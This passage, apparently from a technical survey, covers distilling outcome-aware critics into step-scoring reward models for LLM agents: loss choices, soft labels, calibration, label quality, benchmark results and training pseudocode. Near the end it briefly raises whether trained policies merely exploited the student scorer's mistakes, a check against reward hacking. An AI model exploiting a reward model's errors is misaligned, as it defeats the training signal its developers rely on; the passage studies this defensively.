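The simplest student answers with one of two label tokens. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Shepherd*, used "True" and "False", each of which is a single token in their model's vocabulary. If $z_{\text{True}}$ and $z_{\text{False}}$ are the model's raw scores (logits) for the two tokens, the step's score is

$$r_t = \frac{e^{z_{\text{True}}}}{e^{z_{\text{True}}}+e^{z_{\text{False}}}} = \sigma(z_{\text{True}}-z_{\text{False}})$$

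where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This needs no change to the model's architecture. *Athena* (2025), which trains process reward models for problems with images, chooses hard labels partly because they work with the standard language-modelling loss.

A regression head is a small added layer that turns the model's internal representation of a step into a number. It suits graded labels such as ABSeeker's scores from 0 to 2, but ordinary text-generation software may need changes to run it.

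Both forms take little compute at run time. A scalar reward usually takes a single forward pass, whereas generating text takes one pass for every new token (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026). If a marker follows each step, a single pass over a trajectory can score all its steps.

If the developer writes the critic's labels into the training text after each step, the student's input includes the labels of earlier steps when it scores later ones. Under rules like AgentEvolver's, those labels reveal the outcome. After training, the student would have only its own predictions in their place. The developer can avoid this problem by leaving the labels out of the input and computing the loss at the markers.

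The third form is a written judgement. Zheng and colleagues describe a model that writes a critique of the step and then scores the step based on that critique. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, collects comparisons of speed and output length. In one, scoring 1,000 samples took 18.7 seconds without a written judgement and 92.5 seconds with one. In another, the scalar model produced one token per judgement and the writing model about 900. For 19,200 trajectories of 64 steps each, 900 tokens per step would total about 1.1 billion tokens, which could cancel much of the computation saved by replacing the critic. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) tries to reduce this computation by compressing the written evaluation into a sequence of internal vectors.

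There is little evidence that written reasoning helps a step scorer. Chen and colleagues trained their model with and without it and used each version to choose among candidate actions in AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone tasks. The agent picked the right type of action 81.1% of the time with the reasoning and 80.9% without. Label tokens are the better starting point for scoring every step of every trajectory. Written judgements make more sense for a small number of doubtful steps, or where a person will read the explanation.

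### Hard labels, soft labels and pairs

Let $y_t$ be the critic's label for step $t$, with 1 for GOOD and 0 for BAD. The usual loss, which *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* gives for scores based on the prefix, is cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t}\big[y_t\log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\big]$$

Training uses the log loss from the previous section, so a student that sees only the prefix minimises it by predicting the average label for each prefix. For example, a GOOD step with a score of 0.6 adds 0.51 to the loss, and one with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11.

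The same formula works with soft labels. If the critic labels a step GOOD in four of five calls, $y_t$ is 0.8. The formula is linear in $y_t$, so training on 0.8 has the same effect as training on four copies labelled GOOD and one labelled BAD. A majority vote would round 0.8 up to 1 and discard the fact that one call disagreed.

The gradient with respect to the student's logit is $r_t - y_t$, so its size depends on the student's prediction as well as the label. A label of 0.5 produces no gradient if the student already predicts 0.5, but a large one if it predicts 0.95. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025), which trains a mathematics model on soft Monte Carlo labels, is therefore only partly right to argue that labels near 0.5 produce weaker gradients and so regularise the training.

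Repeated calls are also a poor use of a fixed budget if new trajectories are cheap. Suppose the developer wants to estimate the average label for a type of step with $B$ critic calls, making $K$ calls on each trajectory. If $b$ is the variance between trajectories and $w$ the variance between calls on the same trajectory, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{Kb + w}{B}$$

which is smallest when $K = 1$. If the two variances are equal, making five calls per trajectory triples the variance compared with labelling five times as many trajectories once. It makes more sense to repeat calls on a sample, to measure the critic's consistency, or where running the agent costs more than the critic.

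If the critic's token probabilities are available, a single call can provide a soft label. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a student by reinforcement learning on a score built from a language model's probabilities, without step labels or reference answers. The student located the first error in reasoning up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same kind of model used directly as a judge. For a regression head with graded labels, the usual loss is the squared error, $(r_t - y_t)^2$, which also trains the student to predict the average label.

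Pairwise ranking uses comparisons instead of separate labels. If the critic prefers action $a$ to action $a'$ after the same history $h$, and the student's raw scores are $s(h,a)$ and $s(h,a')$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(h,a) - s(h,a')\big)$$

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) trains on pairs of candidate actions from the same web page state. Each test item has one preferred action and four rejected ones, so random choice would be right 20% of the time. *AgentArk* (2026), which distils debates between several agents into a single agent, also uses a contrastive loss, so that its process reward model learns relative rather than absolute correctness.

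Ranking works well for a student that guides a running agent, because the agent also chooses between actions available in the same state. But adding the same number to every score at a state leaves the loss unchanged, so scores from different states are not comparable unless the developer adds another constraint. For example, the student might rank the second Tokarev search above its alternatives and still give it a lower raw score than the useless third search.

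Suitable pairs are also rare in the critic's data. Eight attempts at a task start from the same state but soon diverge, and the data includes results only for the actions the agent took. To get more pairs, the developer has to restore earlier states and try other actions, or have the critic compare actions without hindsight.

### Rare labels, long trajectories and calibration

Bad steps can be scarce in training data. In the data for SRR-Judge, 3 was by far the most common rating, and only nine steps were rated 1. The researchers sampled fewer steps rated 3 to 5, tripled those rated 2, and created 10,000 examples for the lowest rating by pairing histories with unrelated actions. But unrelated actions are easy to spot, so a model probably learns little from these examples about the plausible mistakes that agents make.

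A developer can instead multiply the loss on BAD steps by a class weight or, like Chen and colleagues, train on equal numbers of good and bad steps. Both methods shift the scores. Suppose 90% of steps are GOOD in normal use, but the student trains on an even mixture. A score of 0.5 then corresponds to odds of 1 to 1 in the training data but 9 to 1 in normal use, where the step has a 0.9 probability of being GOOD. For a score of 0.2, that probability is 0.69. The ranking of steps does not change, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag far too many steps as BAD.

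The developer can also give doubtful labels less weight. *DC-W2S* checks whether labellers agree with each other and whether they judge similar steps consistently. The second check can expose an isolated odd label, but not a mistake that the critic makes on every similar step.

Training on long trajectories takes a lot of compute if every step is a separate example. With 64 equal steps and 131,000 tokens, the prefixes add up to about 4.3 million tokens, 32 times the length of the trajectory. Scoring at markers avoids this repetition. If the trajectory does not fit into the student's context, the developer can shorten old observations and keep the instruction and every action. Actions take up little space, and the student needs them to recognise repeated searches. The developer must shorten observations the same way in training and in use.

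Longer trajectories also count for more if the developer adds up the losses from every step, so a trajectory of 100 steps has ten times the weight of one with ten. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, found a similar imbalance when training judges for mathematics, code and safety answers. The three domains had equal numbers of prompts, but mathematics accounted for 63% of the generated tokens. Giving each domain equal weight in the loss raised accuracy by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety, and left mathematics almost unchanged. For agents, the developer can average the loss within each trajectory and then give each environment equal weight.

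The last adjustment is calibration. A student is calibrated to the critic if, for example, the critic labels about 70% of the steps that the student scores near 0.7 as GOOD. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To calculate it, the developer groups steps by score, finds the gap between the average score and the share of GOOD labels in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by group size.

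Platt scaling corrects the scores by fitting two numbers, $a$ and $c$, on tasks that the student has not trained on:

$$\tilde r_t = \sigma(a z_t + c)$$

Here $z_t$ is the student's logit, and the fit minimises cross-entropy. If the calibration data has the normal mix of labels, the fit also corrects the shift from class balancing. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), 100 labels were enough to cut a model's calibration error on steps of mathematical reasoning from 0.073 to 0.011. For agents, it is better to take those labels from many tasks, since 100 steps from five trajectories contain much less information.

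Calibration may not carry over to a new environment. In the same study, an ordinary judge's probabilities were read from its output tokens, and a correction fitted on one domain made them worse calibrated on all four others. The study's own model transferred better, except on code. A student with label tokens resembles the ordinary judge, so its calibration needs to be checked in every environment.

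### Rewards instead of labels

Besides SRR-Judge, four published experiments show how these choices work in practice. Each covers only part of the procedure for distilling an outcome-aware critic into a step scorer.

| Experiment | Student | Source of labels | Training data | Did the labeller see the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | 1.7B | 32B judge | Size not reported | Yes, and the whole trajectory |
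| Chen and colleagues | 7B | People | 52,000 steps | Apparently not |
| Wang, Lin and colleagues | 8B | Rules, then a reasoning model | 4,162 steps, then 358 pairs | Reference answer and whole trajectory |
| Su and colleagues | 7B | Three 7B specialist judges | 74,086 pairs of answers | No |

The experiment by Wang, Wu and colleagues is the closest in design. The student read an ALFWorld trajectory up to step $t$, wrote a short reason and labelled the step positive, neutral or negative. The judge then read the whole trajectory and its outcome. The experiment is therefore evidence about hindsight as well as distillation, and the first section's claim to the contrary was wrong.

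The judge did not show the student the correct label. It returned a reward according to these rules:

- about +0.8 if the student's label was right in hindsight;
- about +0.2 if it was one category off;
- about −0.8 if it was the opposite of the right one;
- −1.0 if the format was invalid.

The judge also added 0.2 if the facts clearly supported the student's reason and subtracted 0.2 if they contradicted it. The total had to stay between −1 and 1.

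These rewards favour neutral labels. Suppose that, given the prefix, the right label is positive with probability $q$ and otherwise negative. Ignoring the adjustment for the reason, answering "positive" gives an average reward of $0.8q - 0.8(1-q)$, while answering "neutral" always gives 0.2. "Neutral" is therefore the better answer for the student unless one of the other two labels has a probability above 62.5%. In the earlier example, where the critic labelled 55% of steps GOOD, the student's best answer would be "neutral", which gives the agent no reward in later training. Training the student with cross-entropy on the judge's labels would have preserved the 55%.

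As the first section described, the distilled student did not reliably help the agent. The researchers prefer to train one model to act and judge its own steps at the same time. On ALFWorld, a 1.7B model trained this way solved 89.8% of tasks, compared with 72.7% for ordinary GRPO.

Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the fixed training data, and a second experiment is consistent with that explanation. On WebShop, they kept the agent fixed and took the judgements from successively later checkpoints of the joint training. The agent's success rate rose from 18% to 25% and then 27%. But they did not distil the large judge again on fresh trajectories, so the reward scheme or the student's small size could also explain the failure. A developer can guard against the possible problem with fixed data by including data from several checkpoints and retraining periodically.

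### Better labels, better student

Chen and colleagues worked with agents that operate a phone by looking at its screen. Half of their 52,000 steps came from AndroidWorld, an environment with 116 test tasks, and half from AndroidControl. Annotators judged whether each action helped or hindered completing the instruction, and the researchers discarded any step marked "unsure". GPT-4o wrote the explanations. The researchers initialized the student from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the same model as the agent, and trained it for two epochs.

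The researchers trained students on labels from different sources to find out how much label quality matters. Each student then chose among three candidate actions at every step of the AndroidWorld tasks. All figures are percentages.

| Source of labels | Label accuracy | Student accuracy | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No student | – | – | 32.8 |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 86 | 86.3 | 33.6 |
| GPT-4o, improved prompt | 92 | 89.7 | 34.4 |
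| People | 98 | 94.9 | 36.2 |

The student's accuracy closely follows the accuracy of its labels, which is good evidence for checking labels before training. The effect on the agent is much less certain, because the results in the last column differ by at most four tasks.

In reinforcement learning, step rewards from the final student raised the agent's success rate from 32.8% to 40.5%, while outcome rewards alone raised it to 37.0%. The gap between the two methods is also about four tasks. The researchers used the student's weights to initialise the value model, a second network that predicts future reward during training, so the step rewards may not account for all of the improvement. AndroidWorld also supplied half of the student's training data, so the result does not show how well the student handles unfamiliar tasks.

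A similar problem occurred on AndroidControl. Using the student to choose among three candidates raised the share of correct action types from 77.4% to 81.1%, but using the agent's own probabilities raised it to 80.8%. Developers should therefore compare a new student with this baseline, which takes little compute, before concluding that distillation helped.

The student also receives only the instruction, the current screen and the action. It does not receive the history, so it could not detect that the third Tokarev search repeats the second.

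### Rules first, then a reasoning model

Wang, Lin and colleagues trained a student for agents that answer questions about long conversations. The agent can search the conversation, add a note to its memory, skip the search results or stop. The data set marks the passages that contain the evidence for each answer, so software can score many steps without calling a model. For a search, it computes

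$$\Delta_t = \big(\mathcal{E}^\star \setminus \mathcal{W}_t\big) \cap \mathcal{R}_t$$

where $\mathcal{E}^\star$ is the set of evidence passages, $\mathcal{W}_t$ the passages already covered by the agent's notes, and $\mathcal{R}_t$ the passages that the search returned. The result is the missing evidence that the search found. A repeated search finds none if the agent has already noted the relevant passage.

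The student, Qwen3-8B, first learned to reproduce the rule scores for 1,248 trajectories from 150 questions. The rules cannot detect whether a note describes its source correctly, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash then reviewed the steps. The researchers kept 358 cases in which DeepSeek's score differed from the rule's by one quality level. In a check of 100 steps, DeepSeek's scores agreed well with human scores (an intraclass correlation of 0.87).

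The second stage used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one text over another. Here, the preferred text $v^+$ is the reasoning model's list of scores, the rejected text $v^-$ is the rules' list, and $x$ is the student's input:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(v^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(v^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p(v^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(v^-\mid x)}\right)$$

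In this formula, $p$ is the student, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from the end of the first stage, and the constant $\beta$, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss keeps the student close to that copy.

Both stages of the student's training helped. An agent trained with the full student reached an F1 score of 61.0 on the LoCoMo conversation benchmark. Omitting the second stage lowered the score to 58.8, and omitting the first lowered it to 57.9. One pair of trajectories shows what the second stage adds. Both cited the same share of the right evidence for a question about a planned camping trip, but one kept mixing the plan with an earlier trip. The student scored that trajectory 0.54 and the other 0.92.

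The method is efficient because rules do most of the labelling and a critic labels only what they miss. The student's input includes the reference answer and the marked evidence, so it can score training questions but cannot guide an agent on new ones. Training averaged the student's step scores into one reward per trajectory, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of giving each step its own credit.

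### Correcting judgements that the student wrote

A student that writes judgements usually trains on its teacher's text. In use, it continues its own text, so an early mistake can lead to text unlike anything in the training data. The final label also contributes only one of the 900 terms in the loss for a 900-token judgement.

Su and colleagues avoid the first problem by having the student write the judgement and a teacher correct it token by token. If the student gave its token $j_t$ a probability of $p(j_t)$, and the teacher gives it $q(j_t)$ after reading the same text up to that point, the training signal is

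$$a_t = \operatorname{clip}\big(\log q(j_t) - \log p(j_t),\,-10,\,10\big)$$

Clipping keeps the signal between −10 and 10. If the student gave "correct" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gave it 0.1, the signal is −1.79, and training makes the word less likely. On average, these updates reduce the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

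The teachers were three judges the same size as the student, one trained on mathematics, one on code and one on safety, so the experiment combined specialists rather than compressing a larger model. The table shows average accuracy on 16 test sets.

| Starting model | Mixed reinforcement learning | Distilled student | Specialist teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.5 | 75.4 | 77.4 |
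| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 72.7 | 76.1 | 75.1 |

Distillation outperformed training one judge on all three domains with a reward for correct verdicts. The student outperformed its teachers on average with only one of the starting models. Giving the teachers written criteria that the students could not read accounted for part of the distilled students' accuracy. In a separate comparison on 12 of the test sets, this raised the DeepSeek-based student's accuracy by 1.7 points but lengthened the average judgement from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens.

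A developer could try the same arrangement with an outcome-aware critic by showing the teacher the outcome and the student only the prefix. Nobody has tested this on agents' steps. The teacher might favour confident statements about events the student cannot foresee, whereas the student can apply general criteria to what it reads. The method also requires the teacher's token probabilities and, in this form, a shared vocabulary, which rules out many commercial critics.

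### One complete run

The pseudocode below trains a prefix-only student with two label tokens and hard labels. The numbers are reasonable starting values, not published optima.

```
# 1. Split the tasks before running any agent
groups = group_related(tasks)          # near-copies stay together
train, valid, calib, test = split(groups, 70%, 10%, 10%, 10%)
test_sets = [test, tasks_from_an_unused_environment]

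# 2. Collect trajectories, failures included
for task in train, valid, calib and every set in test_sets:
    for policy in several_models_and_checkpoints:
        save run(policy, task), attempted twice
remove near-duplicates from train
keep at most 10 trajectories per task in train

# 3. Label every step with the outcome-aware critic
for each trajectory T:
    labels = critic(all steps of T, outcome of T)
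    if the number of labels differs from the number of steps:
        call the critic again; set T aside if it fails twice
    save the prompt, response, critic version and policy version
check a sample of the labels; stop here if they fail

# 4. Build the input without labels, outcome or episode length
function build(T):
    text = instruction
    for each step in T:
        text += action + observation + marker
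    return text, shortened by one fixed rule if too long

# 5. Train
weight[GOOD] = 1
weight[BAD]  = min(10, count(GOOD) / count(BAD))   # from train only
for epoch in 1..3:
    for batch in shuffle(train trajectories):
        batch_loss = 0
        for T in batch:
            z = student logits at the markers: True minus False
            r = sigmoid(z)
            step_loss = -weight[y] * (y*log(r) + (1-y)*log(1-r))
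            batch_loss += mean(step_loss over T)
        update student to reduce batch_loss / size(batch)
    measure unweighted log loss on valid
    keep the best checkpoint; stop if the loss has risen

# 6. Calibrate on tasks the student has not seen
fit a, c to minimise log loss of sigmoid(a*z + c) on calib
freeze student, a and c

# 7. Test once, separately for each set in test_sets
compare the student with:
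    the critic's labels
    always answering GOOD
    the policy's own action probabilities
save student, a, c, the splits and the shortening rule
```

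## Measuring what was lost

A distilled student can closely match its critic on one measure but fall well short on another. Wan and colleagues tested their 9B judge on CUAStepBench, a benchmark they built from 278 computer-use tasks in 177 applications. People judged whether each attempt succeeded and whether each of the 5,634 steps was correct. The table compares the student with the same judging system running on much larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.0-Flash. For steps, F1 is the harmonic mean of the last two columns. All figures are percentages.

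| Judge | F1, whole attempts | F1, error steps | Error steps caught | Flagged steps that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large models | 74.9 | 45.7 | 43.0 | 48.7 |
| Distilled 9B | 74.2 | 38.0 | 33.1 | 44.5 |

The student lost 0.7 points on whole attempts and 7.7 points on individual steps. A developer who tested only its verdicts on attempts would conclude that distillation had lost almost nothing. The loss would also be hard to see in plain accuracy, since only about 9% of the steps are errors.

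The comparison has two weaknesses. The student learned from an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, so the large models in the table are not exactly its teacher. Wan and colleagues also kept only tasks where the system, running on its teacher models, gave an uncertain verdict on whether the attempt had succeeded. That selection probably lowered the large models' score on whole attempts, so the true loss on whole attempts may exceed 0.7 points.

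### Student, critic and people on the same steps

Agreement with the critic measures how well the student copies the critic, which is different from how often the student is right. To measure both, a developer needs labels from the student, the critic and people on the same held-out steps.

The clearest published example comes from research outside language-model agents. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 check written instructions for everyday tasks, such as glazing nuts in a slow cooker, for any mistake serious enough to prevent success. They trained an 8B student on 73,000 of GPT-5's judgements and compared both models with the majority verdict of three people on 200 sets of instructions. The kappas in the table are calculated from the paper's agreement rates for each label.

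| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Student with GPT-5 | 90.5% | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 with people | 83.0% | 0.66 |
| Student with people | 80.5% | 0.61 |

Because there are only two possible labels, the three agreement rates also determine each model's accuracy, measured against the human majority.

| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 right | 154 | 12 |
| GPT-5 wrong | 7 | 27 |

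The student disagreed with its critic, GPT-5, in 19 cases, and human annotators agreed with the student in 7 of them. A test that measured only agreement with the critic would count all 19 as student errors. Training averages out some of the critic's random mistakes, so a student can be right where its critic is wrong, but this student still repeated 27 of GPT-5's 34 errors. Some of those 34 may be annotator mistakes instead, since individual annotators agreed with the others only 85% to 88% of the time.

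Overall, the student was right in five fewer cases than GPT-5, a loss of 2.5 points. If the two models were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7 would occur in about 36% of such tests. The sample is therefore too small to show that the student is less accurate than its critic.

The same arithmetic can reduce the labeling this test requires for agents. When the student and the critic give a step the same binary label, both are right or both are wrong, so only their disagreements affect which is more accurate. Suppose they disagree on 200 of 2,000 held-out steps. People need to label only those 200, without knowing which label came from which model. If they agree with the critic 120 times and with the student 80 times, the student's accuracy is 2 points lower than the critic's, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Finding the mistakes that both models make still requires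 a separate random sample.

A developer should also compare the student's agreement with the critic to the highest agreement the student could realistically reach. That limit depends on how consistent the critic is and, for a prefix-only student, on the fact that the critic sees what happens after each step and the student doesn't.

### Measures for different uses

Each use of the student's scores depends on a different ability.

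| Use of the scores | Most informative measure |
|---|---|
| Dividing credit among steps in training | Ranking of steps within a trajectory |
| Stopping or rewinding a running agent | First-error detection |
| Applying a threshold, or sending doubtful steps to the critic | Calibration error |
| Choosing among candidate actions | Best-of-N selection |
| Training a policy | Success of the trained policy |

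**Ranking within a trajectory.** Let $G$ and $B$ be the steps of one trajectory that the critic labelled GOOD and BAD, and let $r_i$ be the student's score for step $i$. The ranking score is the share of GOOD–BAD pairs that the student puts in the right order, with ties counting as half:

$$W = \frac{1}{|G|\,|B|}\sum_{i\in G}\sum_{j\in B}\Big(\mathbb{1}[r_i>r_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[r_i=r_j]\Big)$$

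Random scores give a $W$ of 0.5 on average. Suppose the student gives the four Tokarev searches 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the critic labelled only the third BAD. The student correctly ranks the first and fourth searches above the third but wrongly ranks the second below it, so $W$ is 0.67. The developer averages $W$ over all trajectories that contain both labels.

A student that only predicts the outcome gives every step in a trajectory the same score, so its $W$ is exactly 0.5, no matter how often it agrees with the critic.

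First-error detection tests whether the student puts its first BAD label at the right step. The test is strict because a single false alarm at an earlier step fails it. A student that labels each step correctly 95% of the time, independently of the other steps, would find a first error at step 20 in only 36% of cases.

People also find it hard to locate the first serious mistake. In the study by Chang and colleagues, annotators' agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, was 0.59 on whether the instructions contained a serious mistake but only 0.31 on where the first one occurred. It therefore makes sense to report how far the student's choice is from the labelled step as well as the share of exact matches.

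**Calibration error.** A student can rank steps perfectly and still score them all too high, which matters when software compares the scores with a fixed threshold. Even a student perfectly calibrated to the critic will be overconfident by human standards if the critic labels too many steps GOOD.

**Best-of-N selection.** The agent proposes $N$ actions, the student picks one, and the developer measures how many tasks the agent solves. If $S$ is the success rate with each way of choosing, the share of the critic's benefit that the student keeps is

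$$\frac{S_{\text{student}}-S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{critic}}-S_{\text{random}}}$$

An outcome-aware critic cannot make this choice in a live run, because the outcome does not exist yet. The developer can either run every candidate to the end before calling the critic or have the critic choose without the outcome. The second option takes much less compute, but it compares the student with a weaker version of its teacher.

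A share like this is also unstable when the differences are small. In the closest agent experiment, by Zhang and colleagues, the SRR-Judge student kept 60% on Xbench-DeepSearch. That figure depends on a 4.7-point gap between student and teacher, which is only 1.4 times its standard error over three runs. The agent also proposed only one action at each step, and the judge could rewrite it, so the experiment does not isolate the student's ability to choose between actions.

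**Success of the trained policy.** The developer trains the same agent twice, once with rewards from the critic and once with rewards from the student, and compares the two policies on new tasks. This is the most direct test of a student that will supply training rewards, but it also requires the most compute.

### Small losses outside agents

*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the smallest losses. Its 27B teacher was trained to judge generated images on qualities such as realism and how well they match the request. The teacher writes out its reasoning, then gives a probability to each possible rating. The 9B student learned to reproduce those probabilities directly, without the reasoning. The table shows how often each model ranked two images for the same request in the same order as people did, and how its scores correlated with human ratings.

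| Model | Same order as people | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 27B teacher, with reasoning | 89.6% | 0.76 |
| 9B student, without reasoning | 88.6% | 0.74 |
| 9B trained by reinforcement learning, with reasoning | 84.0% | 0.63 |
| 9B trained on human scores, without reasoning | 74.6% | 0.53 |

The student came within one point of its teacher while producing a single token per score. The 9B model that reasoned before scoring wrote about 750 tokens and was less accurate. For a model of this size, the teacher's probabilities were evidently much better training targets than single human scores.

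Losses this small are unlikely for agents. The students in *Z-Reward* and *How2Everything* received all the information their teachers did, so they could lose accuracy only through imperfect learning. A prefix-only student of an outcome-aware critic can also lose accuracy because it lacks information its teacher used.

Work on recommendation provides evidence on how much the training method matters when the judge stays the same. *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (RecGPT Team, 2025) describes a system that predicts product tags for users of the shopping site Taobao and writes short explanations of its recommendations. Several evaluators assess each output on separate criteria, and a reviewer model combines their assessments into a grade of Superior, Average or Bad. Running all of them during reinforcement learning would take too much computation, so the team distilled the grades into a reward model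 that returns one number. This model starts from the judge's weights, so it avoids the repeated calls but is no smaller than the judge.

The team trained the reward model in two ways. Point-wise training treats each output separately. List-wise training compares each Superior or Average output $y$ with the set $L$ of lower-graded outputs in the same group, using the loss

$$-\log\frac{e^{f(y)}}{e^{f(y)}+\sum_{y'\in L}e^{f(y')}}$$

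where $f$ is the reward model's score. The loss falls as $y$ scores further above the lower-graded outputs. The table shows the results for policies trained with each reward model.

| Reward model | Hit rate of 30 predicted tags | Explanations that people rated high-quality |
|---|---|---|
| Point-wise | 31.24% | 37.64% |
| List-wise | 32.60% | 40.73% |

Before reinforcement learning, the hit rate was 29.20%. Point-wise training raised it by 2.0 points and list-wise training by 3.4. One likely reason for the difference is that the policy was trained with GRPO, which uses only differences between outputs in the same group, so the order of the scores matters more than their exact values. The team does not compare these policies with one trained on the judge's own grades, so the results measure the loss from a weaker training method but not the total loss from distillation.

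### Trained and prompted scorers on computer-use tasks

A prompted model is the natural alternative to a trained student. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a scorer that needs no training. A general model divides a finished trajectory into groups of steps toward the same subgoal, scores the steps within each group, and then judges how much each group contributed to the task. Shang, Liu and colleagues compared this scorer with Wan and colleagues' SeekJudge on the error steps of CUAStepBench. All figures are percentages.

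| Method | Model | Error steps caught | Flagged steps that were errors | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | Qwen3.5-9B | 24.9 | 42.5 | 31.4 |
| SeekJudge | Qwen3.5-9B after distillation | 33.3 | 44.5 | 38.1 |
| SeekJudge | Qwen3.6-27B | 30.8 | 44.0 | 36.3 |
| Grouping | Qwen3.5-9B | 63.9 | 28.0 | 38.9 |
| Grouping | Qwen3.6-27B | 57.0 | 30.9 | 40.1 |

In SeekJudge, distillation raised the 9B model's F1 by 6.7 points, which put it above an undistilled model three times its size and closed a little under half of the gap to the large models' 45.7. But the undistilled 9B model reached about the same F1 with the grouping method, so a better prompting procedure is worth trying before distillation.

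The distilled student and the 9B grouping scorer have similar F1 scores but make very different mistakes. Of the roughly 500 error steps in the benchmark, the student would miss about 330, and it would wrongly flag about 210 sound steps. The grouping scorer would miss only about 180 errors but wrongly flag about 820 sound steps. As a training reward, the student would therefore let more errors pass, while the grouping scorer would penalise more good actions. None of these scorers is strong, although all of them beat the F1 of about 16% that flagging every step would give.

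CUARewardBench, the other benchmark in the study, contains 346 key actions taken by seven agents using ten categories of desktop software. People labelled each action good or bad, and labelling every action good would be right 53% of the time. GPT-5 reached 77.7% with the better of two standard prompts. The grouping method reached 81.2% with the 27B model and 69.1% with the 9B model, so prompting did not remove the larger model's advantage on this benchmark.

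Shang and colleagues examined the 65 actions that their 27B scorer got wrong. Of these errors, 27 came from missing knowledge of how the application worked; for example, the scorer accepted the wrong menu as the route to a setting. Another 15 came from misreading screenshots or clicks. A smaller student is likely to have even less knowledge of unfamiliar software.

### Unfamiliar tools and tasks

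Narrow training can leave a scorer no better than a general model that wasn't trained for scoring. SE-WSM-7B is a trained step judge that, according to Wan and colleagues, covers only a narrow set of Chrome tasks. On the broader CUARewardBench, it judged 54.9% of actions correctly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model of the same size, scored 55.8% with the same prompt.

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly, with 984 decisions collected from agents that use software tools. Each test item contains the history, a correct action and a plausible wrong one, and the scorer has to choose between the two actions. The items come from four older benchmarks. Li and colleagues trained 4B scorers on parts of two of them, BFCL and ToolSandbox, and kept all items from the same instruction on the same side of the train-test split. They used the other two, GTA and ToolTalk, only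 for testing.

The training labels came from a process much like outcome-aware criticism. For failed attempts, a language model read the whole trajectory and a reference solution, located the first wrong step and proposed a correction. The student saw only the history and the two actions. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over each pair of benchmarks.

| Scorer | BFCL and ToolSandbox (used in training) | GTA and ToolTalk (new) |
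|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 34.0 | 64.9 |
| 4B, supervised, answer only | 62.7 | 51.6 |
| 4B, supervised, with reasoning | 70.4 | 56.0 |
| 4B, reinforcement learning | 78.2 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 63.9 | 84.9 |
| Claude-4.5-haiku, prompted | 58.0 | 92.3 |

Supervised training greatly improved accuracy on familiar benchmarks but made the model worse than its untrained version on new ones. With answers only, it was barely better than chance. This is a serious concern for distillation, which usually trains the student by supervised learning on the critic's labels. Reinforcement learning on the same choice between two actions improved accuracy on both the familiar and new pairs of benchmarks, although the evidence comes from a single model size.

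Averaged over all four benchmarks, the best student scored 78.6%, compared with 75.1% for the best prompted model. Its whole advantage came from the two benchmarks it had trained on. On the other two, it was 6 to 13 points behind the two prompted models in the table. Even that advantage is hard to interpret, because GPT-5 chose the correct action in only 44.1% of BFCL items, below the 50% expected from guessing. The BFCL labels may follow conventions that a prompted model has not learned, in which case the student's 86.4% partly reflects learning those conventions.

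Li and colleagues also checked whether accuracy on the benchmark predicts usefulness. They used different models to choose the best of eight samples on GTA and BFCL, and models with higher accuracy produced larger gains. Models with accuracy below 50% often made the agent worse. This supports pairwise accuracy as a test that takes little compute for a student that will guide an agent, but only when it is measured on the tools the agent will use. Before using a student with new tools, a developer should repeat the test on those tools and include the untrained base model as a baseline.

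### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have trained the same agent with an outcome-aware critic and with its distilled student while keeping everything else the same. The nearest experiments each lack something essential:

- CriticSearch compared critics of different sizes in the same training, but the smaller ones were not students of the larger.
- Wang and colleagues, whose distilled student made training unstable, had no run with rewards from the 32B judge itself, so the judge's labels could have been the problem.
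- Shang and colleagues trained agents with step rewards from their own scorer and from SeekJudge. The agents solved 34.5% and 31.4% of tasks on average, with standard deviations above 5 points over three evaluations, and neither scorer was distilled from the other.

Chang and colleagues used a cheaper check that would also work for agents. They trained policies with rewards from their student, then had GPT-5 score the results. The improvements remained, so the policies had not merely learned to exploit the student's mistakes. This check cannot show whether training with GPT-5 itself would have produced better policies.

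The full comparison is feasible but needs repeated runs. Wan and colleagues found that test success varied between identical training runs with a standard deviation of about 2 points. The difference between two single runs therefore has a standard error of 2.8 points, which could easily hide a 3-point loss. Reducing the standard error to 1.5 points would take four runs with each reward.

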